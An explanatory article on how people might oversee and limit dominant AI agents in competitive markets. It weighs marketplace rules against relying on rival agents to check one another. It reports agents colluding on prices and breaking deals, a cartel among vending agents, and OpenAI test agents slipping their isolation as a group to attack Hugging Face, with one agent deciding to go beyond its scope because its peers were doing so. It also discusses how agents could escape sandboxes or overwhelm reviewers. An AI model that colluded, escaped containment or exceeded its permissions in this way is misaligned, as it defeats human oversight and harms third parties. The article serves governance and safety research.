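# Human oversight of dominant AI agents in competitive ecosystems

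## What it means for one AI agent to dominate others

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, accounts or other software, rather than only producing text. A system that advertises a used bicycle, haggles with buyers and closes the sale is an agent, while a chatbot that only suggests a price is not. Definitions differ mainly in how much independence they require. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) uses the term for systems that pursue complex goals over time with only limited human oversight. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of products already in use, has the more practical requirement that a system be able to write to a computer and choose its own tools.

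In 2025 the AI company Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of an office vending machine, with instructions to stock it, set prices and make a profit. Gardhouse and colleagues recount that Claude found the speciality drinks people wanted and adjusted its stock to their tastes. But it also sold novelty metal cubes below cost, offered employees steep discounts when they prompted it, and lost money over the month.

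Claude ran that shop alone, but dominance only becomes an issue in an agent ecosystem, a population of AI agents with different owners or goals that compete and trade in a shared environment. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) imagine two personal assistants trying to book the same holiday room for their users. One lets the other have the room in exchange for a payment, which it later spends on a request its user cares about more. With millions of users, such trades would form an economy of their own, which they expect to arise by accident and with few barriers between it and the human economy. Its agents could make thousands of decisions in an instant, so people would often have to set the rules in advance.

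A dominant agent is an agent, or a group acting as one, whose share of resources, capability or influence lets it set terms for the rest. An agent that wins most of its auctions is successful but not dominant, as long as the others can still trade elsewhere or ignore it. An overseer is a person, institution or AI system with the task of watching agents and the authority to intervene. A limit is a restriction the overseer imposes, such as a cap, a charge, a slower rate of action, a loss of permissions or a halt.

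### Who or what is in the lead

"The leader" can be a single agent, many copies of one model, a coalition of agents, or the company or person who owns them. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar list of who might gain too much power, and adds the orchestrator, an agent that assigns work to other agents.

Copies of AI agents cause problems because there is no settled way to count them. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical household assistant that offers to speed up the internet connection. It makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of cheap open-source agents to probe nearby routers. Three months later, the FBI comes to the house because one of these systems used a defence contractor's network. The agents that probed the routers no longer exist. Arbel and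 colleagues point out that penalising the wrong agent does not deter the one that caused the harm. They propose tying every agent's actions to a human owner, and they see computing power as a source of leverage because an agent needs it to run, whatever its goals.

Agents from different makers can form a coalition. The testing company Andon Labs runs a simulation in which AI models manage competing vending machines. In one version, Futurism reported, Claude organised a cartel and the price of bottled water rose to $3. This is collusion, which means coordination between supposedly independent agents at the expense of others, with or without explicit communication. Collusion doesn't always last. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) describes a later test in which models from three companies could email each other under pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol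 proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it.

Owners need no such agreement, since they can give all their agents the same instructions. They can also switch the model those agents run on. The technology commentator Evans (2026) wrote in July that the top AI labs overtake each other every month or two and that none has a lasting lead. That is somewhat reassuring about the labs, but much less so about a firm that runs a hundred thousand agents and moves them to whichever model is currently best.

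A limit aimed at one form of dominance can miss the others. Suppose a marketplace lets no agent hold more than 5% of its computing power. An owner with fifteen agents at 4% each can then hold 60% without breaking the rule. Applying the limit to owners instead would still allow three mid-sized firms whose agents have settled on a common price. A ban on price agreements would catch those firms, but not fifteen unrelated customers whose agents behave alike because they are all copies of one model.

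Something close to this happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents that it had meant to isolate from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for each other through a shared software store, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The isolation was a limit on single agents, and they got past it as a group. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds in a summary under the same title that one internal OpenAI model was the main one involved and that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. The group was therefore a coalition made up largely of copies, so the two categories overlap in practice.

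The liability rules now taking shape also assume a single agent, even though Srinivasan (2026) describes systems in which a primary agent splits a user's request into subtasks and passes them to specialist agents, often from different companies.

### Resources, capability and influence

An agent can be ahead in what it owns, what it can do, or how much other agents follow it. There is evidence of each, but most of it shows agents gaining an advantage, and only some shows anything that deserves to be called dominance.

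On resources, *Market-Bench* (Zheng, Duan and colleagues, 2026) set twenty language models against one another as shopkeepers. Each started with 22,500 in funds, bid for scarce stock in auctions, then set prices and wrote a slogan that affected which buyers noticed it. Averaged over ten runs of six rounds each, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a profit of 36,589 and Gemini 2.5 Flash made 26,104, while fourteen of the twenty made less than 3,500. The two leaders built up capital early, kept their advantage, and took a little over half of all the profit. Some of the spread has a simple cause (one model made no money because it never produced a valid bid). The market as a whole stayed within the range that economists count as competitive, and no shopkeeper was able to dictate terms.

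The best evidence on capability comes from trades of real goods. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees, each with $100 to spend. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, and in two of the runs it randomly gave some people the strong model Claude Opus 4.5 and others the small Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. One broken folding bike, with the same buyer and seller, sold for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku. People did not notice the difference, and rated the fairness of deals at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a seven-point scale.

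The pilot was small, its volunteers all came from one company, and the edge was a modest couple of dollars per deal. But agents can trade far more often than people can, so a small edge could add up, and the losing side won't complain about an edge it can't see. Every agent in the market was a Claude, so the same company had supplied the winning agent in every case.

An agent can gain influence over others without money. In the OpenAI incident, one agent became a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the message board during its active periods. Other agents passed its work further down. Of 30 agent records that METR sampled at random, nine showed assignments that traced back to it. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the group. Of the three cases, this comes closest to one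 agent setting terms for others, but the coordinator's position was not stable. Its share of assignments fell from around 20% on 9 July to around 5% two days later, as its own activity dropped and other large coordinators became more active. An overseer who removed it on 11 July would have changed little.

### How a small edge becomes a large share

The three kinds of advantage reinforce one another. An agent that negotiates better earns more money, which it can spend on computing power to run more agents. A simple growth model illustrates why this worries people, though it is not a forecast.

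Let R be the leader's holdings divided by everyone else's holdings combined. If the leader's holdings grow at a rate *a* and everyone else's at a rate *b*, both compounding continuously, then after a time *t*

R(t) = R(0) × e^((a − b) × t)

and the leader's share of the total is R / (1 + R). Only the difference between the two rates matters. A booming market and a stagnant one give the same answer.

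A leader with a 20% share and an advantage of 5 percentage points an hour starts at R = 20/80 = 0.25. To reach a 50% share, where R = 1, it needs a fourfold increase in R. The natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39, so this takes 1.39 / 0.05, or about 28 hours. After another 28 hours, the leader has 80%. An agent that starts at 1% with the same advantage needs about 92 hours to reach 50%. Its share is below 20% for the first 64 of those hours, so for most of that time it still looks like one competitor among many.

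In the model, if an overseer wipes out half the leader's holdings once its share reaches 50%, the share drops to a third but returns to 50% in about 14 hours. If the overseer instead removes the leader's growth advantage, with a charge or a cap on expansion, the share stays at 50% while the charge or cap is in place.

All of this assumes that the advantage stays constant, which is a strong assumption because rivals copy what works and markets run out of customers. The six rounds that Zheng and colleagues ran are too few to tell whether such a lead keeps widening or levels off. None of these studies measured an advantage of 5 points an hour, either. At 5 points a week, the same rise from 20% to 50% takes 28 weeks, and ordinary institutions can do a good deal in that time.

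### Monitoring, challenging and weakening

Monitoring means finding out what agents are doing and how far ahead any of them is. Outsiders did some of this after the OpenAI incident. Two METR staff and a researcher from the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 agent transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. That was too much to read, so they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also started more than two weeks after the attack. They were not overseers in the full sense, because they had no power to give orders.

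Challenging an agent means contesting its decisions or its position, for instance by demanding reasons, sending in an inspector or setting another agent against it. When Anthropic repeated its vending experiment, it put a second AI agent in charge of the shopkeeper as "CEO". Results in Anthropic's own offices improved substantially, but it is hard to say how much the CEO contributed, because Anthropic had improved the models at the same time. A shop run the same way at the offices of the *Wall Street Journal* lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation.

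Weakening an agent means using limits to reduce what it has or can do. Hugging Face did this on 13 July when it cut the agents' access to its systems. Many of the agents' runs had already ended by then, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure continued after that date. Hugging Face could only remove access to its own systems. An overseer with a wider reach could slow an agent down everywhere it operates, or halt it.

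### Where people disagree

People who accept this still disagree about the remedy. Some would build limits into the marketplaces where agents trade, using charges, quotas and circuit breakers (automatic rules that slow or halt activity when a measured quantity crosses a threshold) to restrain an agent that gets too far ahead. Tomašev and colleagues would also monitor for groups of agents that are more capable together than any member is alone. Others would rely on rivalry between agents, because they think only a strong agent can keep up with another strong agent. A third group wants a standing stopping authority, which is the legal or institutional right to order that a running system be halted, and the technical means to enforce that order. Still others think all of these remedies come too late, because competition rewards whoever drops human oversight first. They think people must set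 limits before any agent dominates.

Much of the disagreement comes down to a handful of questions, most of them about facts:

- Does competition restrain the strongest agents, or does it feed them? The case for rivalry needs the first answer and the case for early limits assumes the second.
- Can overseers tell which agents are becoming dominant, when a leader may be spread over many copies or several owners? A threshold that counts the wrong unit will never trip.
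- Can people intervene fast enough? An advantage measured in points per hour and one measured in points per week call for quite different institutions.
- Can a weaker overseer, human or AI, watch a stronger agent without missing what matters or falling for a trick?
- Will agents be corrigible, that is, let people correct them or switch them off? And will they enforce limits on each other, or collude to get round them?
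- Who checks the overseers? A body that can halt any agent is an obvious target for capture, which means control by those it is meant to oversee, or by anyone who wants to use it for private ends.

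## The case for limits built into the marketplaces where agents trade

Most AI safety research tries to make a single system behave well. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind think this leaves a large gap, because the first AI with abilities as broad as a person's may not be a single system. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (December 2025), they propose putting much of the protection into the rules of the markets where agents trade. These rules would bind every agent in the market, however its maker trained it. Agents would still have to meet minimum safety standards, and monitoring and outside regulation would add further layers. The researchers hope these layers won't all fail for the same reason.

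### Why a network might be easier to govern

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do any task people routinely do. Tomašev and colleagues' "patchwork AGI" hypothesis is that this ability may first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. In their example, one agent splits up the job of writing a financial report, a second searches for news and company filings, a third pulls out the revenue figures, and a fourth writes code to look for trends. The first agent then assembles the report, which none of them could have produced alone.

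They expect such networks mainly because of cost. The best models are too expensive for most jobs, so firms will buy cheaper specialists, and shared communication standards let those specialists find and hire one another. Nobody needs to plan any of this, and the network may become generally capable gradually, though a better orchestrator could also make that happen suddenly.

One of their premises is weaker now. When they wrote, most models could not finish software tasks that take a person three hours. The best models now often finish tasks that take a day or more, so a single system may well reach that point first. The market rules would still be useful then, because several such systems would have to deal with each other.

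They also claim that a network may be easier to govern than one powerful system. To predict what a single system will do, an overseer has to understand its internal reasoning, which is mostly opaque. Agents in a network have to send messages, make payments and rent computing power, and an overseer can record, price or block all of these without understanding the agents' reasoning. But this only helps if the overseer can make sense of the records. The investigators of the OpenAI incident, for example, had more records than they could read.

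*Fundamental Market Design as a Layer of AI-Agent Alignment* (Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić, 2026) points out that market rules can also encourage bad behaviour. Many exchanges process orders one at a time as they arrive, so a slightly faster trader can react first to news and take out-of-date offers. Agents will race for speed under this rule even if nobody trained them to. In a frequent batch auction, the exchange instead treats all orders that arrive within a short interval as simultaneous, so traders have to compete on price, though prices adjust a little less smoothly. This weakens a leader whose advantage comes from speed, and the exchange doesn't have to identify the leader or penalise anyone. Inverso and colleagues argue for this way of thinking but do not test it on AI agents.

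### Enforced rules against written ones

One good experiment tests whether enforcement adds anything beyond telling agents how to behave. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) put pairs of language models in charge of two firms that sold the same two goods. Each firm chose how much of each good to make, and prices fell as total output rose. The firms could collude by dividing the goods so that each made only one.

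With no rules, collusion was severe in 50% of 90 runs. A written ban in the models' instructions reduced this to 44%, though one model, GPT-5 Mini, colluded more on average with the ban than without it. Penalties enforced by a simple program with no AI in it reduced the rate to 5.6%. The program checked public sales figures for signs of collusion, such as one firm making most of a good. It first warned the firm, then fined it 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profits, and suspended it as a last resort. Over the 90 runs, it issued 427 fines and 12 suspensions.

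The reasoning behind the penalties is simple. If *p* is the chance that the program detects collusion and acts on it, *S* is the expected loss to the firm when it does, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding, then deterrence works when

pS ≥ Δπ

If collusion brings in an extra $1,000 and the program catches it a quarter of the time, the penalty must cost the firm at least $4,000 to cancel the expected gain. A companion paper, also called *Institutional AI* (2026), describes the general aim as making compliance each agent's best option, whatever its preferences.

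The result is impressive, but the measures used to score collusion largely overlapped with the ones that triggered fines. Some firms may have learned to keep those measures low without competing much harder. Total profits fell by only 16%, and the fines account for some of that. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) adds that such experiments often have just two agents and a fixed way of interacting, so they differ greatly from an open market with thousands of agents.

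### Sandboxes with gates

A sandbox is an enclosed market for agents. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues call it impermeable if nothing inside can affect the human economy, and permeable if trade can flow in and out. They think a completely sealed market would be useless, so people would have to choose and guard the openings. Agents would get outside data only through vetted connections, and a person would approve payments, messages and code before they took effect outside. These checks would always apply to everything that crossed the boundary. The agents might also use their own currency, so that a crash among them would do less damage to ordinary money. Most of the burden would fall on users, whose agents would have to wait for approval.

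Agents could escape through any of the connections to the outside that make the market useful. Tomašev and colleagues concede that a very capable system could manipulate the people who review requests at those connections, or send them more requests than they can check. The OpenAI agents did find a way out of their isolation.

A marketplace that limits agents can also lose business. If it makes agents wait for a human and another marketplace doesn't, many customers will go to the faster one. Tomašev and colleagues describe permeability as a collective property that no single actor controls. Keeping business inside a sandbox is probably harder than building secure gates, because better engineering won't solve the problem. A sandbox needs either a law that keeps agents inside it or some benefit that they can't get elsewhere, such as reliable payments.

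### Charges for harm

A charge for harm makes an agent pay for the damage it does to others. Tomašev and colleagues use the example of a database that many agents search. An agent that fills it with near-duplicates makes everyone else's searches slower and less accurate. The operator could therefore base the fee for each new entry on its similarity to existing ones, so that an entry that is 95% redundant would cost a lot and a new, verifiable one very little. The agent's owner would pay the fee and pass some of it on to customers. However, most harms are harder to measure than duplication.

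*Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (Aiersilan and Savitt, 2026) reports a simulation of harm charges. The simulation could not test whether charges make agents behave better, because its agents followed fixed scripts. As the charge rose from zero to its full rate, the average chance that an accepted trade was harmful stayed at 31.5%, while total welfare fell from 262 to −67. The full rate was also too high. Under the simulation's payoff equations, each party to a trade pays for the whole harm, so together they pay for it twice. When each paid half, total welfare was still positive, at 97.

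In a companion simulation where the standard for accepting a trade could adapt, harm fell by 34%, and welfare at the full charge was 137% better than under a fixed standard. Charges seem to work only on agents that can adjust to them, which language models presumably can.

Charges for harm would also help careful agents survive. Safety checks take time and computing power, so a careful agent is slower and more expensive than a reckless one. Customers who can't tell them apart will choose the reckless one. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes a similar point about firms, which gain from speed while nobody puts a price on the risk from unchecked work. Tomašev and colleagues suggest safety certificates that would let careful agents charge more, but admit that people often can't estimate the risks of a complex task in advance.

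*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) proposes a stricter approach, tying an agent's economic permissions to its performance in robustness audits rather than to its capability. This would work even if customers didn't care about safety. But the marketplace would have to turn away agents that bring in money, and a less careful marketplace would accept them. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), another proposal for governing agent economies, acknowledges that its measures against monopolies do not address the problem of safer agents losing out.

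### Small taxes and a levy on the leader

When each action costs an agent almost nothing, it can make thousands of offers to wear down the other side, or keep probing a service for weaknesses. A small tax on every interaction would discourage this. Economists have proposed similar taxes to calm financial trading. The tax would apply without evidence of harm, so honest agents would pay it too, and those that trade most often would pay the most.

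In Aiersilan and Savitt's simulations, raising such a tax from 0% to 30% cut total welfare from 136 to 72, while the chance of harm rose slightly, from 29% to 31%. These agents were also scripted and none were spammers, so the results are weak evidence about whether the tax would stop spam. They do give some idea of how much it might reduce the welfare of agents that don't spam.

A tax that hits everyone equally would also do little about dominance. In the growth model from the previous section, a tax that cuts every agent's growth rate by 3 percentage points leaves the leader's 5-point advantage unchanged, so the leader still goes from a 20% share to 50% in about 28 hours. A tax on each interaction would slow the leader's gain in share only if the leader traded more often relative to its size than the others did.

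A levy on the leader alone would be more effective:

- If it removes the whole 5-point advantage, the leader's share stays at 20%.
- If it removes half, the rise to 50% takes twice as long, or about 55 hours.
- If it removes 4 of the 5 points, the rise takes about 139 hours.

The marketplace can gain a lot of time even if the levy's rate isn't exactly right. But it has to identify the leader and keep collecting the levy, because the old growth rate returns as soon as the levy ends.

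### Forfeitable deposits

Tomašev and colleagues propose that an agent put down a deposit before taking on a high-stakes task. If an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently, the deposit would go to the injured party or to an insurance pool.

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models when such limits would work. In an example using parameters from the paper's simulations, an agent handles $1,000 of other people's money each round. It can earn an honest fee of $60, or steal $700 and spend $50 to start again under a new name. If it values each round 10% less than the one before, a future of honest work is worth $60 / 0.1 = $600 to it. Theft is worth $700 − $50 = $650, so the agent steals.

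If the marketplace now requires a deposit of $300, theft is worth only $350. Tying up the deposit costs the agent 3%, or $9, each round, so its honest earnings fall to $51 and its future honest work is worth $510. That is still more than it could get by stealing, so it stays honest.

The honest agent has lost 15% of its income in the process. Gatta and colleagues also find that a larger deposit never increases the effort honest agents put into their work and can reduce it. They recommend the smallest deposit that prevents theft. A good reputation can't reliably replace a deposit, because a trusted agent handles more money and so has more to steal.

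Deposits work much better against fraud than against dominance. A rich leader can post a large deposit more easily than a newcomer can, so requiring one could even strengthen the leader's position.

### Circuit breakers and capability caps

The limits described so far work mostly through prices, whereas circuit breakers act on the agents directly. Tomašev and colleagues list possible triggers, including a rapid rise in the number of transactions between agents, a burst of newly created tools, and one group of agents taking an unusual share of resources. The response would come in tiers. The lowest would raise transaction costs or limit the rate of requests for particular agents or one part of the market. The highest would pause everything that isn't essential, and people would have to work out what had happened before full operation resumed. A narrow response mainly affects the agents that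 triggered it, while a full pause also hurts people whose agents did nothing wrong.

Choosing the threshold is difficult, quite apart from whether a halt can come in time. Aiersilan and Savitt simulated a breaker that froze any agent whose recent trades looked too harmful:

| Harm level that triggers a freeze | Average chance that a trade is harmful | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 33.5% | 38 |
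| 0.35 | 30.0% | 109 |
| 0.50 | 33.3% | 144 |
| 0.65 or 0.80 | 32.7% | 147 |

The strictest setting was the worst on both counts, and even the best reduced harm by only about 3 percentage points compared with the loosest. In a separate scenario, some agents deliberately stayed just below the threshold. This scenario had the highest total welfare of any, but also the highest level of harm, and all five runs failed the simulation's safety criteria. Keeping thresholds secret might make it harder for agents to stay just below them, at least for a while.

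A capability cap is a limit on what an agent can do or how many resources it can use. The marketplace would impose one if monitoring showed that an agent was monopolising computing power, creating new agents very quickly or suddenly doing much better on test tasks. It would quarantine the agent and put strict quotas on its resources. Some barriers would be in place from the start. For example, an agent that runs code would have to go through a slow, monitored gateway to reach one that holds data. In an emergency, the marketplace could turn off the tools that agents use to modify themselves.

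The cap on computing power is the limit aimed most directly at a leader that is still growing. If the leader needs more computing power to expand, a fixed quota stops its growth even when nobody knows how large its advantage is. The leader and its customers bear the burden, and some of the triggers will go off when nothing is wrong. For example, a sudden jump in test scores could just mean that a developer has released a better model.

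### Measures against monopolies

A cap imposed late leaves the leader with what it already has. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want to stop any agent, orchestrator, owner or group from gaining an outsized share of power and computing resources. They propose taxing excessive accumulation and placing extra checks on agents that seek too much power. They do not give a tax rate or say what share counts as excessive.

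In the growth model, if a leader already has 80% of the market, a levy that exactly cancels its 5-point advantage leaves its share at 80%. A 7-point levy makes it grow 2 points an hour more slowly than everyone else, so its share falls to 50% in about 69 hours. The larger levy needs a stronger justification because it deliberately puts the leader at a disadvantage rather than just offsetting its advantage.

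Levelling mechanisms are rules that stop early winners from turning their gains into a permanent lead. Tomašev and colleagues only recommend that researchers look into them, but *Virtual Agent Economies* describes a more concrete version. It draws on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's proposal to share out resources fairly by auction. Each user would get the same amount of agent currency, and the marketplace would issue more from time to time. Users' agents would bid with it for computing power, data or priority for urgent tasks. Ideally the result would pass Dworkin's envy test, meaning no user would prefer someone else's resources and leftover currency to their own.

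Equal allowances of credits could break the loop in which winning agents spend their profits on more computing power, but only if winners couldn't buy extra credits with ordinary money or collect several allowances under false names. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) describes simulated fraud in which one agent runs many differently worded listings under separate identities, so false names are a real concern. Tomašev and colleagues would check that each allowance belongs to a different person. They accept that better agents would still bid more cleverly and get more out of what they bought. People who would have paid for more than an equal share would lose out.

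A levy on an agent that leads because it does better work makes its customers worse off and gives everyone less reason to improve. But agents can also lead for reasons that have little to do with merit. In Anthropic's market for employees' belongings, the stronger model got better prices for its own side at the other person's expense. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulates freight markets in which language models choose the carriers. The dominant carrier varied widely from one run to the next, whatever information about trustworthiness the models were given.

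The freight simulations also give a reason to start with mild limits. Business was most concentrated at the beginning, and then limited capacity and rising prices spread some of it out again, at the customers' expense. Concentration still settled at 2.4 times the level that random choice would produce. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* favours making carriers disclose their capacity, which doesn't punish anyone for winning. A marketplace could try disclosure first and reserve the levy for leaders that keep growing. Whoever sets that levy would have a great deal of power over the market, which would give people a reason to seek control of the marketplace.

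### How much of this exists

People have already built some of the basic infrastructure. Gatta and colleagues describe x402, launched in May 2025, which lets software pay for data and computing over the web. Two proposed standards for the Ethereum blockchain add to this. ERC-8004 (August 2025) provides public records of agents' identities and reputations, and ERC-8183 (February 2026) provides a way to hold a customer's payment until an evaluator approves the work. None of these is a levy, a cap or a levelling auction, and holding back a customer's payment is weaker than making the agent risk its own money.

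More ambitious designs are mostly still proposals. *AgentCity* (2026) sets out a constitution for an agent economy on a blockchain, but the language model for one of its main experiments had not yet been chosen. The paper estimates that its current design could govern about 500 to 2,000 agents at once. In its worked example of a mature economy, the treasury takes in about $51,000 a month and pays out about $99,000, mostly because of subsidies linked to reputation.

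Fines for collusion have the best experimental support. They also come closest to testing a levy on dominance, because the program treated high concentration as a warning sign in itself. A fined firm could not get relief until concentration fell to a level that, with two firms, means a split of about 77 to 23. Charges for harm, transaction taxes and circuit breakers have been tested in simulations with mostly scripted agents, and deposits have been studied in a mathematical model. Levelling auctions and caps on a leader's computing power are still only proposals, and Tomašev and colleagues say that many of their measures still need developing in practice.

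## The case for letting rival agents check the strongest

The limits in the previous section depend on people being able to set a levy, read the warning signs and keep agents from leaving. Some writers doubt that people will be able to do this once agents are much faster and more capable than humans, and would rather have other agents do the checking. They think people should keep several AIs with different aims in competition and side with whichever best serves human interests.

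### Brin's argument from history

David Brin, a physicist and science fiction writer, made the best-known version of this case in Wired's 2023 article *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*. The Foresight Institute's *Mind Children* traces the idea further back, to a book of the same name by the roboticist Hans Moravec.

Brin starts from how societies have restrained powerful people. He argues that kings and thieves got round the moral codes meant to bind them, and that only other powerful people ever held them back, competing under rules in courts, markets, science, elections and sport. Brin calls this reciprocal accountability. A lawyer, for example, will look for holes in the other side's case that a judge would never have time to find. Brin repeated the claim in January 2026 in *The future is not determined by AI's capabilities*, describing such competition as the only method that ever tamed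 human predators.

For AI, the argument is mainly about speed. Brin expects that soon only AIs will be quick enough to catch other AIs cheating, so he thinks people should pay them to do it. Rivals improve along with the agents they watch, while a regulator has to catch up with each new generation. Rivals could also report harmful conduct that nobody had thought to forbid.

Rival AIs can check one another only if they are separate, and Brin wants them to be distinct individuals of roughly equal strength. He thinks most people instead picture future AI as a few systems run by big companies or governments, a mass of programs that copy themselves everywhere, or one system that absorbs all the others. He compares these to feudalism, chaos and despotism, and thinks none of them leaves room for real rivals. Under his proposal, to be trusted, each highly capable AI would keep a core part of itself,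 its "Soul Kernel", in one known piece of hardware. Customers and rivals could query that hardware to confirm which AI they were dealing with, and refuse to trade with any AI that had no such hardware. Less capable AIs would need a registered one to vouch for them. This would help with the counting problem that Arbel and colleagues describe, because somebody would have to answer for each of the household assistant's seventeen copies.

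In a blog post from July 2023, *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, Brin lists three things that people would have to arrange soon:

- The most capable AIs need incentives to become individuals. Rivalry between them is impossible, he writes, if a corporation or a government controls them all.
- They need rewards for exposing each other's faults, such as extra memory, processing power or access to physical resources.
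- AIs that grow and behave well should be allowed to reproduce, by splitting into smaller ones that can still compete fairly.

The second condition is dangerous without the third. Suppose five agents each hold a fifth of the computing power, and an agent that exposes a wrongdoer receives the wrongdoer's share. An agent that exposes one wrongdoer then has 40%. If it exposes another, it has 60%, and rewarding good behaviour has produced a dominant agent. Splitting that agent into three would restore equal sizes, but if the three are copies, they will tend to have the same blind spots and may have little reason to report each other. Brin allows for splitting modelled on sexual reproduction, which would presumably mix traits from different AIs, though he doesn't explain how that would work.

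The analogy with people is also weaker than it looks. A lawyer can't make a thousand copies of herself overnight, and if she loses a case, the police will stop the winner from seizing her house. Brin accepts part of this. He agrees with a reader that competitive games need rules and referees, and he expects some AIs to cheat. He also admits that he doesn't know whether his plan will work, but he thinks nothing else can. But if the referees have to be stronger than any player, rivalry alone can't keep the strongest AIs in check.

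### The argument that perfect alignment is impossible

Alignment means getting AI systems to act in line with human values and intentions. *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody can guarantee alignment in a sufficiently capable system, so people should make use of misalignment instead of trying to eliminate it. A shorter version appeared in the journal *PNAS Nexus* in April 2026.

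Their central argument goes like this:

1. A system with general intelligence must be computationally universal, meaning that it can run any program that any computer can run. More restricted systems can be predictable, but they would be too limited to count as generally intelligent.
2. Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. This is known as the halting problem.
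3. Take any program and input, and build an agent that runs that program in the background. If the program stops, the agent's answers settle on a constant value. If it never stops, the answers keep changing forever.
4. A procedure that could tell whether any given agent's answers will settle could therefore also tell whether any given program will stop. Turing showed that this is impossible, so no such procedure exists.
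5. Adding a second system to control the first doesn't solve the problem, because the second system has the same kind of limits.

They also appeal to Kurt Gödel's theorem that any sufficiently rich and consistent mathematical system contains true statements it cannot prove. An AI that meets such statements would have to fall back on rules of thumb or outside data, which would make its behaviour harder to predict.

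Steps 2 to 4 are sound, but they show only that no single test works for every possible agent, which is much too weak to support the conclusion. A test may still work for a particular agent, and developers can choose to build agents that are easier to test. People can also limit an agent without predicting what it will do. A marketplace can refuse every payment above $100 without knowing what the agent will try to buy, and a timer can stop an agent after an hour by cutting its power, whatever program it is running. Such limits sometimes fail, for instance when an agent finds another way to pay or persuades someone to raise the cap, but their failure rate can't be inferred from the halting problem.

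Settling down is also different from being safe, since an agent could settle into defrauding its customers, or harmlessly invent new recipes forever. Rice's theorem, a standard result in computer science, extends the impossibility to almost any question about what a program will do, which would include whether it does harm. But it too applies only to methods that must give the right answer for all programs.

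A more awkward problem is that the remedy depends on steering AI behaviour, which Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues write is also impossible, by the same proof. They repeat this claim in the *Supplementary Information of Neurodivergent Influenceability in Agentic AI*, which accompanies the journal version. Yet they want people to nudge agents, or team up with friendly ones, to counteract harmful ones.

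The most sensible response is to distinguish guarantees from influence. In King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026), Hector Zenil, the senior author, says that strong AI cannot be fully controlled but that agents can still influence one another without central control. The journal version calls this "soft controllability". This position is reasonable, but it applies equally to safety training, spending caps and off switches, which can also be useful without a guarantee. The proof therefore gives no reason to prefer rivalry to these other safeguards, and the choice depends on which works better in practice. Another 2025 paper, described in Springer Nature Research Communities' *General intelligence and the limits of assured alignment*, starts from a similar premise and recommends monitoring and adaptive governance.

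### Managed misalignment and the five-agent calculation

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues propose a remedy they call managed misalignment, in which developers deliberately give agents different aims. One agent might maximise total welfare, another follow strict moral rules, a third seek the truth and a fourth look for novelty. The researchers call this variety "agentic neurodivergence" and compare it to an ecosystem, where diversity increases resilience. If one agent became harmful, the others would counterbalance it.

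They support this with a claim about probability. If the agents' aims are unrelated, they write, the chance that all of them turn harmful at once falls exponentially as their number grows. When each of *n* independent agents has a probability *p* of being harmful,

P(all harmful) = pⁿ

With five agents and p = 0.1, this gives 0.1⁵, or 0.00001, which is one in 100,000. The calculation is correct, but one harmful agent may be enough to cause a disaster. The chance of having at least one is

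P(at least one harmful) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of five agents independently has a 10% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 0.41. With twenty agents, it rises to 0.88. Adding agents therefore makes a harmful one more likely, though it also raises the chance that some agent will be left to resist it. Whether adding agents is worthwhile depends on how well the others can contain a harmful one, which the formula leaves out.

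Independence is the other weak point. Suppose there is a 2% chance that all five agents share a flaw that makes them all harmful, perhaps because they learned from the same data. Each agent's overall risk is still 10%, and the agents are otherwise independent. The risks then change as follows:

| Outcome among five agents | Fully independent | 2% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| All five harmful | 0.00001 | 0.02 |
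| At least three harmful | 0.009 | 0.025 |
| At least one harmful | 0.41 | 0.36 |

The chance that all five are harmful is about 2,000 times higher than before. Adding more agents won't bring that chance below 2%, because the flaw affects them too.

There are good reasons to expect rival agents to share flaws. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues themselves suggest that shared biases in the training data may explain why the commercial models in their experiment resembled one another. Different aims don't guarantee independence either, since an agent that seeks profit and one that seeks novelty could both need more computing power and take it from people.

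Agents can also draw one another into bad behaviour. During the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, one OpenAI agent recognised that the attack was outside its intended scope. According to Social Europe's *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, its recorded reasoning then cited the other agents' behaviour as a reason to join in: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." These agents came from one company and had similar tasks, so they were far from the varied population that Brin and Zenil want. But rivals have to observe each other to check each other, and that contact also lets bad behaviour spread.

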